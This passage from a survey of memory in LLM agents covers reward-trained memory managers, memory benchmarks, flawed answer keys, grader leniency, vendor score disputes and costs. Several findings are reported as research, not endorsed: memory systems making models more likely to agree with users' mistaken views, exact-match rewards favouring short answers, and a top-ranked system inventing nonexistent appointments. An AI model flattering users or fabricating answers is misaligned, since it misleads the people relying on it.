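The state *s* consists of the context window *C*, the store *M* and the task *T*. The action *a* is either a memory operation or an ordinary step, such as writing an answer. The trajectory τ is the whole sequence of states and actions, and its reward *R* depends mainly on the final answer. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximize the average reward.

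*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) treats memory management as a partially observable decision process, a standard framework for making choices with incomplete information. The language model has access to its context window and whatever it fetches from the store, but not to the questions the user will ask later. For example, if the user mentions a nut allergy in March, saving it takes a little effort but has no benefit until the user asks for a macaron recipe in June.

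### Which note deserves the credit

Many of these methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model attempts the same task several times, and the software compares each attempt's reward *r*<sub>i</sub> with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of four attempts succeed, each successful attempt gets +1 and each failed one gets −1. Training then makes every action in the successful attempts more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely.

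Training on whether the final answer is right can discourage good notes. If, in one attempt, the model saves a note about an allergy in March and deletes it by mistake in May, its answer in June is wrong, and training discourages both the note and the deletion. Over many attempts such errors partly cancel out, because attempts in which the model saves the note still succeed more often than those in which it doesn't. But the training signal weakens as more sessions separate a note from its use.

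Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, point out that the comparison is also unfair. By May, each attempt has a different store, and one that lost the allergy in April will probably fail whatever it does next. They therefore combine two kinds of reward:

1. The model works through the whole conversation several times. Each session's reward depends only on the final questions whose evidence comes from that session.
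2. The software picks some sessions at random. For each, it restores the store from just before that session in one of the attempts, and the model repeats only that session several times. The software tests the resulting stores immediately and compares them with one another.

Because the repeats start from the same store, any difference between them comes from that session. The repeats can't show whether a note survives until June, so the method still needs the first reward.

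On LoCoMo, this raised F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer, from 46.6 with ordinary GRPO to 49.7. Starting with easy cases mattered much more. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues trained on up to 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. Without this progression, F1 fell to 24.1, and 46.5% of the evidence needed for the answers was missing from the store, compared with 6.7% with it.

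The method relies on recorded conversations with labels showing which session contains the answer to each question. Nobody can repeat a month of interaction with a real user, and real users' questions don't come with these labels.

### Memory-R1: learning from 152 questions

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) avoids most of the delay by training on one operation at a time. GPT-4o-mini first builds a store from the preceding part of a conversation. The model in training, called the memory manager, then adds, updates or deletes an entry, or leaves the store unchanged, as in the original Mem0. A second model answers a question linked to the latest message, and the reward is 1 if its answer matches the correct answer exactly and 0 otherwise. In a separate stage, the researchers train this second model to pick out the useful entries from 60 retrieved memories. They use only 152 questions from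 LoCoMo for training.

In one conversation, a speaker named Joanna is allergic to most reptiles and to animals with fur, and later mentions turtles and cockroaches. The untrained manager treated this as a contradiction. It deleted the old note and saved a new one that mentioned only turtles and cockroaches, which lost the record of her allergy to animals with fur. The trained manager added the new information to the old note.

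The table gives F1 on LoCoMo before the slash, and the percentage of answers that a judging model accepted after it:

| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, untrained | 30.4 / 45.7 | 30.6 / 53.3 |
| Trained to imitate GPT-5 | 42.8 / 58.8 | 39.5 / 61.1 |
| Memory-R1, trained by reward | 45.0 / 62.7 | 43.1 / 61.5 |

Imitating a stronger model produced most of the improvement. With Qwen2.5, the judge accepted only slightly more answers after training by reward than after imitation.

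Rewarding exact matches also favours short answers, which raises F1 even if the answers contain no more correct information than before. When the researchers instead rewarded the answering model for answers the judge accepted, the share of accepted answers rose from 57.5% to 63.6%, but F1 fell from 41.1 to 33.7 because the answers became longer.

### MemAgent: 700 rewrites of one page

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to read texts much longer than its context window. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and rewrites a memory of about 1,000 tokens after each piece. At the end, it answers a question from this memory alone. Training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and applies that reward to all the rewrites that led to the answer. The training data were 32,768 examples built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles,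 followed by 2,560 harder examples of up to 60,000 tokens.

These are the percentages of correct answers on new HotpotQA questions, by length of text in tokens:

| Method, all with Qwen2.5-7B | 7,000 | 224,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text placed directly in the window | 52.3 | 13.3 | 1.6 | – |
| Embedding search, best eight passages | 75.0 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| MemAgent | 81.3 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 71.9 |

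The plain model could take in only 120,000 tokens, so its low scores on longer texts are unsurprising. Embedding search is a fairer comparison. It doesn't require training the answering model, and at 3.5 million tokens it was only seven points behind, a difference of nine questions out of 128.

At that length, MemAgent rewrites its memory about 700 times. A fact from the middle of the text has to survive 350 rewrites, so to lose so little accuracy overall, the model must preserve it each time with a probability well above 99.9%. Repeated rewriting damaged agents' lessons, but MemAgent has the question in view throughout and can keep what is relevant to it. An assistant that is told about an allergy in March can't foresee a later question about macarons. The result is therefore better evidence for compaction in the middle of a task than for remembering a user.

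The memory can fill up even when the model can see the question. In one failed case, it was full of irrelevant details by the 60th piece. In the 289th piece, the model found the company it was looking for, but it added the name at the end of its notes, where the length limit cut it off.

### AgeMem: one model with six tools

AgeMem, the system in *Agentic Memory*, trains a single model to manage both its store and its context window. The model can add, update, delete and retrieve entries, summarise parts of the conversation, and filter out irrelevant messages. Each training run has three stages. First, the model comes across facts in casual conversation. The software then clears the context window but leaves the store, and sends unrelated messages as a distraction. Finally, it asks a question that the model can answer only with what it has saved.

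Besides scoring the answer, the reward gives points for keeping the context short, saving notes that another model rates as useful, and making at least one update or deletion, even an unnecessary one. After training, Qwen2.5-7B updated 0.13 entries per task and deleted 0.08, compared with almost none before. The only training data was HotpotQA, whose facts don't change over time, so it is hard to tell whether these edits were useful.

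Qwen2.5-7B averaged 28.1 across five tests without a memory, 33.4 with the six tools but no training, and 42.0 after training. Mem0 reached 37.1 without training, so a small model may do better with a simple fixed procedure than with six tools it hasn't learned to use. On HotpotQA, training raised the score from 45.4 to 50.9 with a reward for the answer alone, and to 54.4 with the full reward.

### Supersede: a reward for the current fact

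*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) rewards a model only for giving the current value of a fact that has changed. After each session, the model rewrites its notes, which are limited to 300 characters, and never sees the session again. In one practice episode, a user settles in Chicago, moves to Atlanta three sessions later, and then talks about a desk, the weather and a recipe. The model must say where the user lives now. The software can also deduct points for an outdated answer, but Patel did not use this option in the training run.

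Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 2,000 such episodes, and its average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. Training then stopped by itself, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, and there are none when every attempt succeeds. On 78 real questions from LongMemEval, correct answers rose from 7 to 13 (9.0% to 16.7%). This was a single run, and the six-question gain could be due to chance. In the training episodes, each change is stated plainly ("I'm in Atlanta now"), whereas people often only imply it, so harder episodes might teach the model more.

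### What carries over

MemAgent is the clearest example of training that transfers to longer histories. It was trained on texts of at most 60,000 tokens, and the training carried over to texts of 3.5 million. Patel tested the trained model only on histories of about two sessions. When Patel lengthened the history to about 48 sessions, untrained GPT-4.1-mini's score on 25 questions fell from 68% to 28%, and giving it 24 times as much room for notes didn't help.

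Some learned memory skills also transfer to other tasks. After training on HotpotQA alone, AgeMem with Qwen2.5-7B rose from 28.7 to 35.6 on ScienceWorld's simple experiments and from 37.9 to 41.1 on ALFWorld's household chores. Memory-R1 raised the share of accepted answers on LongMemEval from 44.2% to 55.4% with Llama and from 53.2% to 57.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. With another training algorithm, however, Qwen2.5-7B's share fell to 47.4%, even though its F1 improved.

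Researchers who report success with other base models have usually repeated the training on each one. Memory-R1 did this with Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. F1 rose for all three, while the share of accepted answers changed by +17, −1 and +13 points respectively. A developer who switches to a new model therefore has to repeat the training, but can keep the existing notes, since any model can read them. GPT-OSS-120B reached an F1 of 49.7 when it answered questions from notes written by Memory-R2's trained model, and 30.6 with notes written by the untrained model.

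### Experience without a growing store

Su trains a small model to predict what a situation should bring to mind, which stores the experience itself in the model's weights. In Su's example, a machine carries a heavy load, vibrates slightly much later, and makes a positioning error after another delay. No single record shows the connection, so a language model periodically compares many records, and the rules that hold up are used to train the small model. After the first two events, the small model can then suggest checking the positioning before the error occurs.

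With 30,000 past situations, this took 0.04 milliseconds per query, compared with 0.36 for the method it replaced. Both times are negligible compared with how long a language model takes to answer, so the greater benefit is that the assistant doesn't need a history that keeps growing.

Once a small model has been trained on an assistant's memories, people can no longer read what the assistant has learned. For example, an assistant may have learned that proposals should open with the price. If that advice is a line in a file, the user can see that it comes from three rejected drafts at the old firm, limit it to that firm's clients, or delete it. After training, the user notices only that drafts in Oslo still open with the price. A developer can remove the rejected drafts from the training data, but the habit remains until someone retrains the model, and only further tests can show whether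 it has gone. Su acknowledges that explicit memories keep the original evidence accessible, and the design retains recent records for patterns that aren't settled yet. Exact facts, such as the new address, still need a memory store.

### Stronger models without extra training

In Patel's experiments, a stronger model without training, GPT-4.1-mini, answered 57.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 16.7% for a small trained model, Qwen2.5-3B. Both had the same 300-character limit on their notes, and the same program graded their answers. Even GPT-5.4 did worse with such short notes, scoring 77% compared with 92% when it had the full history, though a somewhat more lenient model graded its answers.

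Better retrieval can also work about as well as training. RaMem, the untrained system from Yang and colleagues that matches memories to the right occasion, had an F1 of 44.6 on LoCoMo with Qwen3-8B, about the same as Memory-R1. With GPT-4.1-mini it reached 54.2, compared with 50.6 for Memory-R2 with a trained answering model. These comparisons are rough because the experiments used different base models and test questions.

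The evidence on file tools is less direct. In Anthropic's database experiment, the newest Claude models clearly benefited from a memory folder with hardly any instructions. They had no special training for the experiment, but they may have practised with similar tools during their original training. Memory-R1, Memory-R2, MemAgent, AgeMem and Supersede trained only models with at most 14 billion parameters. Patel also tested GPT-5.4 with notes it wrote itself, but these were a single 300-character text, not files that it could search and edit.

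Most people building an assistant in late 2026 would probably do better to use a stronger model than to train a small one. Training makes more sense when the assistant has to use a small model, for example because it runs on the user's own computer. Companies that build leading models could also benefit from these training methods, because most of the strong models tested on ARC-AGI puzzles did no better when they managed their own memory.

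## How memory is tested and what it costs

Developers usually rely on test scores to choose between a stronger model, a trained one and a more elaborate memory. In nearly all memory tests, a system takes in a long record of conversations or documents and answers questions about it, and a grader compares the answers with a key.

### What the tests contain

LoCoMo, published in 2024, is a set of conversations that language models wrote from made-up characters and timelines and that people then checked. The original conversations averaged about 9,000 tokens, according to Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026). Most researchers now use ten longer ones, which have about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens each, as Li and colleagues report in their tests of LycheeMemory. These ten come with 1,986 questions. Most researchers drop the 446 that the conversations don't answer and grade the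 other 1,540, which require finding a single remark, combining several, giving a date, or making an inference that also needs general knowledge.

LongMemEval, also from 2024, uses chats between a user and an assistant. Each of its 500 questions has its own chat history. A history has about 115,000 tokens in 40 sessions in the short version, LongMemEval-S, and about 1.5 million tokens in 500 sessions in the long version, LongMemEval-M. The questions cover facts, preferences, dates, information spread over several sessions, and facts that have changed. Some ask about events that never happened, and the system should decline to answer them. When a fact has changed, the grader accepts an answer that gives the new value even if it also gives the old one, so an assistant that gave a courier both the Oslo and the Lisbon address might pass.

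BEAM (2026) has 100 conversations of up to 10 million tokens and 2,000 questions. It tests ten abilities, among them putting events in order, following standing instructions and resolving contradictions. Each question *q* has a list of *n*<sub>q</sub> criteria, and a model gives each criterion a mark *r* of 0, 0.5 or 1. The score for a set of questions *Q* is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{n_q} \sum_{i=1}^{n_q} r_{q,i}$$

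An answer that meets half the criteria therefore earns half a point, where LoCoMo's grader would have to call it right or wrong.

MemoryAgentBench gives the system text one piece at a time, for a total of between 103,000 and 1.44 million tokens. The system has to store what it needs from each piece before it gets the next. It has to look things up, learn a labelling scheme from examples, understand long stories, and handle numbered statements in which later facts replace earlier ones.

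*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) compares memory strategies rather than products: keeping the last 16 turns, searching by embeddings, a graph, summaries, and recent turns plus a web search. On 200 questions from LoCoMo, embedding search returned the right session among its first five results 57.3% of the time, and none of the other strategies exceeded 0.5%. The gap is less informative than it looks because 16 turns out of 600 could hardly contain the answer, and the graph was built by a simple language program rather than a language model. A 7-billion-parameter model both wrote the answers and graded how well the retrieved text supported them. Five retrieved turns of about 20 tokens each should total about 100 tokens, but the reported total is several thousand. The software may have returned much larger pieces of text, which would make the right session easier to find.

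HaluMem addresses a different weakness of these tests by checking extraction, updating and answering separately. If an assistant still gives the Lisbon address in August, it may have failed to save the move, saved it without superseding the old entry, or misread a correct store. A test that grades only the answer gives all three failures the same score of zero.

### Which tests are nearly solved

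The highest recent scores come from quite different designs. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests RAW-RAG, a plain search over the original conversation. *MemStrata* (2026) describes a system that runs a 27-billion-parameter model on a local machine. In SoMem, from *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, the agent arranges its own topic pages.

| Test | Tokens per history | Score | System and date |
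|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 16,000 | 93.7% | RAW-RAG, October 2026 |
| LongMemEval-S | 115,000 | 95% | MemStrata, October 2026 |
| LongMemEval-M | 1.5 million | 85.4% | MemStrata, October 2026 |
| BEAM-100K | 100,000 | 54.0 | SoMem, November 2026 |
| BEAM-1M | 1 million | 64.1 | Mem0, April 2026 |
| BEAM-10M | 10 million | 48.6 | Mem0, April 2026 |
| MemoryAgentBench | 103,000 to 1.44 million | 53.4% | RAW-RAG, October 2026 |

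LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S are nearly solved, so a two-point difference between systems on either benchmark means very little. Systems have much more room to improve on BEAM, MemoryAgentBench and STALE, which includes unannounced changes. One part of MemoryAgentBench requires a system to combine several facts, some of which later statements have replaced. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* collects results for GPT-4o-mini in which methods ranging from long context to graphs answered only 3% to 7% of these questions correctly.

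The two BEAM rows are hard to compare because SoMem and Mem0 used different models and graders, which may explain why the score is higher at a million tokens than at 100,000. When SoMem's developers ran Mem0 on 100,000-token histories, it scored 49.0, well below the 64.1 that Mem0's own company reports for million-token histories.

### Why scores mislead

A memory test should be hard to pass without a memory system. But GPT-6 Luna answered 84.2% of the LoCoMo questions without one, with the whole conversation in its context window. LongMemEval-S also fits easily into a million-token window. Some developers openly use such tests to measure how well a model handles long text. For example, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports results on a short version of BEAM with the entire history in the window and no tools.

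The answer keys contain errors. Penfield Labs, which develops its own memory product, checked all 1,540 LoCoMo questions and found 99 wrong answers, or 6.4% (penfieldlabs, 2026, *We audited LoCoMo*). One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation contains only "this beauty" and a picture captioned as a red sports car. The model name comes from a search term someone used to find the picture. Another answer misdates "last Saturday" by a day, and 24 questions attribute a remark to the wrong speaker. For *LazyMem* (2026), three annotators checked 314 LoCoMo questions and found 19 errors, almost the same rate.

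Because the answer key contains mistakes, a system that was always right would score about 93.6%. RAW-RAG scores slightly higher than that, and two vendors claim 96.1%. A system can score higher than that limit only if it repeats some of the key's mistakes or the grader marks wrong answers as correct.

Penfield Labs tested GPT-4o-mini, the usual grader for LoCoMo, by submitting deliberately wrong answers to every question. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.8% of answers that were on the right topic and left out every detail. A weak search tends to produce this second kind of answer. For example, the grader could accept "Rita mentioned something about the price" when the correct answer was "Rita finished checking the price on June 10".

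Graders are more reliable when they only have to decide whether an answer is acceptable. In a check of 100 answers for *A-TMA* (2026), a person and a Llama model agreed 93% of the time when partly correct answers counted as acceptable. When they had to separate correct, partly correct and incorrect answers, they agreed on 72% of the LoCoMo half. Many of the disagreements were about relative dates and missing qualifiers, details that an assistant needs to get right.

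The choice of answering model often affects scores more than the memory system does. LycheeMemory scored 92.2% on LongMemEval-S with GPT-4.1-mini and 78.8% with GPT-4o-mini. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) reports a lead of 13.8 points over the best published result on BEAM-100K, but warns that the lead reflects the stronger model that read the evidence. Scores also vary widely without a memory system. Full context, which gives the model the entire history, scored 22.2% on LongMemEval-S in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) and 84.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna in *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026).

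### Mem0 against Zep

The best-known dispute about these scores began in April 2025, when Chhikara and colleagues published Mem0's results on LoCoMo. They reported about 68% for their best version and 65.99% for Zep, a competing system they had configured themselves.

In *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep objected to how Mem0's researchers had set up its system for testing. They had given both speakers in each conversation the user role, so the system treated them as one person whose identity changed with every message. They had added dates to the message text instead of the field Zep uses to work out when facts were true. They had also run searches one after another, which made Zep look slow.

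According to Atlan (2026), Zep first claimed a score of 84%. Mem0 recalculated this as 58.44%, alleging that Zep had wrongly counted questions from a category that both companies were supposed to exclude. The size of the difference is consistent with this allegation, since it comes to 394 of 1,540 questions and the excluded category has 446. Zep then corrected its score to 75.14%.

In Mem0's own test, putting the whole conversation into the context window scored about 73%, better than either product, but this result got little attention in the argument.

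Even a careful competitor has to choose test settings, and these can decide the outcome. Mem0's later comparison of the two products lists Zep's published LoCoMo scores, which range from 62% to 83% depending on how much Zep's search returns. It also gives LongMemEval scores of 93.4% for Mem0 and 71.2% for Zep, but Zep got its result with GPT-4o, and Mem0 concedes that the conditions were not identical. Zep claims 94.7% on LoCoMo against 91.6% for Mem0 in *Agent memory built for production*. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) cites several developers who couldn't reproduce published LoCoMo results with Mem0's software.

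### Full history, plain search or a memory system

The fairest comparisons test every memory system with the same models and include two simple alternatives: putting the full history in the context window, and running a plain search over the unedited transcripts. The search is roughly what an assistant has if it saves every session to a text file and indexes the folder.

He et al. tested eleven memory systems with three models on three tests, for 99 combinations. The memory system beat a two-round plain search in nine of them, by at most 3.9 points, and never on LongMemEval-S. The researchers had adjusted the systems to let each read a similar share of its store, so the memory systems didn't lose merely because they retrieved too little.

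One cause was that the systems lost some facts when they built their stores. Memory-R2, the system trained by reward, kept 72.6% of a sample of facts without loss and had no entry for 6.6%. Other facts were in the store but harder to find because the system had split them across entries, mixed them with other material or reworded them.

Bao and colleagues' RAW-RAG cuts conversations into 256-token pieces. It picks 128 by their embeddings, has a second model rank these against the question, and passes on the best 15. It came first among the memory systems in six of seven settings across four tests. On MemoryAgentBench, replacing the pieces with extracted facts lowered its score by 19.6 points, and adding either summaries or a graph lowered it by almost six.

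Plain search has an advantage in these tests, though. He and colleagues found that matching rare words was enough to answer more than half the questions on some benchmarks. People who write test questions usually have the relevant passage in mind and reuse its vocabulary. But when a user with a nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, the request may share no words with the stored note about the allergy, so a plain search could miss it.

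Giving the model the full history works better than retrieving parts of it when one change affects other facts and the model is strong enough to follow the consequences. In the seventh of Bao and colleagues' settings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 63.2% with the full history and 43.2% with RAW-RAG. On questions about knock-on changes, it scored 48% with the full history, 4% with RAW-RAG and 9% with the best memory system. It reached 82% when given only the relevant evidence, so the irrelevant material in the full history lowered its score. GPT-4o-mini did worse with the full history than with RAW-RAG, and got only 4% of the knock-on questions right with either.

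More structure can help when a question needs several connected facts. HippoRAG 2 answered 66% of such questions on one part of MemoryAgentBench, compared with 56% for keyword search and 43% for the full text, all with GPT-4o-mini. SoMem beat the full history by 4.7 points on LoCoMo and 3.1 points on BEAM-100K. Removing the original messages behind its topic pages hurt its performance more than removing the pages themselves. SoMem was compared with six other memory systems but not with a plain search, so it isn't clear how much the pages add to a good index.

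For agents that use tools, Yang and colleagues combined summaries in the context window with word searches of a complete log. In five settings, no other method they tested was both cheaper and more accurate. In one setting, the agent ran about 19 searches per task and used 2.3 times as many tokens as a summary-based method, for a small gain in accuracy.

A sensible default is therefore to use the full history while it fits in the context window and questions are few, and to switch to a plain search over the transcripts after that. A more elaborate store is justified only if it improves on that search for the questions users actually ask.

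### Building, searching and answering

A test score doesn't measure the resources a system used to get it. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, June 2026) measured ten ways of giving an agent a memory. It divided the resources used into construction (turning the history into a store), retrieval (finding entries for a question) and generation (writing the answer).

In one experiment they loaded five histories of about 360,000 tokens and asked 300 questions. Qwen3-32B did all the work on a single graphics processor. Some of the results, including construction:

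| System | Correct | Total time | Model calls | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 47.0% | 16 minutes | 300 | 4.1 kJ |
| Embedding search | 39.8% | 14 minutes | 610 | 4.1 kJ |
| HippoRAG 2 | 44.3% | 44 minutes | 2,743 | 10.1 kJ |
| A-MEM | 42.7% | 11.8 hours | 19,230 | 116 kJ |
| Mem0 | 32.0% | 4.0 hours | 4,538 | 51 kJ |
| Letta | 27.7% | 14.4 hours | 18,394 | 186 kJ |

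The accuracy figures are somewhat unfair to systems that store short facts, because every system could retrieve at most ten entries, and ten passages of conversation contain far more text than ten single sentences. The energy figures depend much less on that limit, because the systems that used the most energy used most of it to build their stores. Building Mem0's store for one history took 1,050 kJ (0.29 kilowatt-hours), while building the keyword index took 32 joules.

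Construction takes a lot of computation because the model repeatedly reads long passages to write very little. In the median system, the model wrote only 4.6% of the tokens processed during construction. Mem0 also handles facts one at a time, which leaves the processor mostly idle. Building ten users' stores at once raised throughput 9.6-fold and power consumption by only a quarter, so the energy per store fell to about an eighth. A company with many users would therefore use much less energy per user than the table implies.

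In return, retrieval and generation can be fast. With GPT-4.1-mini, answering from the full history took about 38 seconds per question, while Mem0 took less than a tenth of a second. But a complicated search can use up the time that a compact store saves. On the same hardware, SimpleMem took 22.6 seconds to begin answering because it plans its searches and repeats them.

Construction can usually run in the background, as long as it finishes before anyone needs the result. Saving a session took about a millisecond with keyword search and around ten seconds with Mem0, though some sessions took more than 100 seconds. If the user mentions the move to Oslo and immediately opens a new session, the assistant may answer from a store that doesn't include it yet. Bao and colleagues also fed a conversation of nearly a million tokens to several systems. RAW-RAG was ready after 20 minutes, while Memora,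 the slowest system to finish, took 27 hours. At that rate, Memora would need almost three hours to process a working day of 100,000 tokens.

Some systems get slower as they store more. Letta, A-MEM and MIRIX compare new material with what they have already stored, so their token use grows faster than the history. None of the ten systems removed anything by default.

### When a memory pays for itself

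Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's store of facts became cheaper than the full history after about ten questions, but the number varies widely between systems. If building a store takes *C* tokens, each answer from it takes *q*, and the history is *H* tokens long, the store uses fewer tokens than rereading once the number of questions *N* satisfies

$$C + Nq < NH \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N > \frac{C}{H - q}$$

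Li and colleagues' measurements with GPT-4.1-mini give *C* and *q* for two systems. When a cached history is billed at a tenth of the normal price, the condition becomes *C* + *Nq* < *H* + 0.1(*N* − 1)*H*.

| History and system | *C* | *q* | Questions needed, no caching | Questions needed, history cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens, LycheeMemory | 204,100 | 4,010 | 18 | never |
| 16,000 tokens, A-MEM | 1,459,900 | 5,560 | 140 | never |
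| 115,000 tokens, LycheeMemory | 304,700 | 8,880 | 3 | 77 |
| 115,000 tokens, A-MEM | 1,264,300 | 15,460 | 13 | never |

"Never" means that asking the store one question uses more tokens than rereading the history from cache. These figures treat all tokens as equally expensive, although providers charge more for those a model writes.

The histories in the table have a fixed length, but an assistant's history keeps growing. Assume that it grows by 100,000 tokens each working day and that the user asks one question about the past every morning, after the cache has expired. Rereading the whole history on day *d* then takes 100,000*d* tokens. LycheeMemory used about 2.65 tokens to process each token of the longer histories, so it would need roughly 265,000 tokens for a day's work and another 9,000 for the question. From the third day on, it would use fewer tokens per day than rereading, and by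 the fifth day it would have used fewer in total. A-MEM, at 11 tokens per token of history, would use fewer per day only from the twelfth day, but a million-token window would be full after ten days.

Plain search needs no language model for construction. It reads fifteen pieces of 256 tokens for each question, or 3,840 tokens, which is fewer than either memory system reads from the longer history. Neither system could therefore ever use fewer tokens in total than plain search. They would have to give better answers or save the user enough time to justify the extra tokens.

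### What the scores leave out

Most of these tests replay a finished record, so the next message is the same whether the assistant remembered correctly or made something up. In daily use, a mistake can affect what follows, as with the mistaken note about a move to Oslo. A longer record doesn't fix this. BEAM's 10 million tokens correspond to about five months of work at 100,000 tokens a day, but the assistant under test didn't take part in that work or act on its own notes. Mem0 adds that the field hasn't settled how long a test must be to represent an assistant that has run for a year, and that public tests barely measure which information a system saves.

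Average scores also count every error equally. A wrong film title and a forgotten nut allergy each lose one point, and on most questions an invented answer is penalized no more than "I don't know". BEAM does test whether a system declines to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. SoMem had the highest overall score on BEAM-100K among the systems compared, but on those questions it scored 23.8 out of 100, below the 32.5 from using the full history. An assistant with these scores would rank first overall but would often invent an appointment when asked about one that doesn't exist.

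Tests that measure harm directly are also disputed. The company Writer reported that memory systems made models up to 25 times more likely to agree with a user's mistaken views, with the highest figure for Mem0. In *Sycophancy is a design choice*, Zep objected that Writer's instructions had told the model to answer "solely" from the retrieved memories. The criticism is fair, because an assistant can normally also use its general knowledge and the current conversation, but Zep has an interest in blaming the prompt and its competitor Mem0.

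Completed work is harder to grade than an answer. MemoryArena comes closer to grading it than most tests do, with tasks that extend over several sessions and need results from earlier ones. Omri and colleagues used 20 of its physics tasks, but they measured delays and missing updates. For the user who moved to Oslo, a useful test would check whether the Almeida proposal went out on time with a price Rita had checked, and count how often the user had to repeat or correct something.
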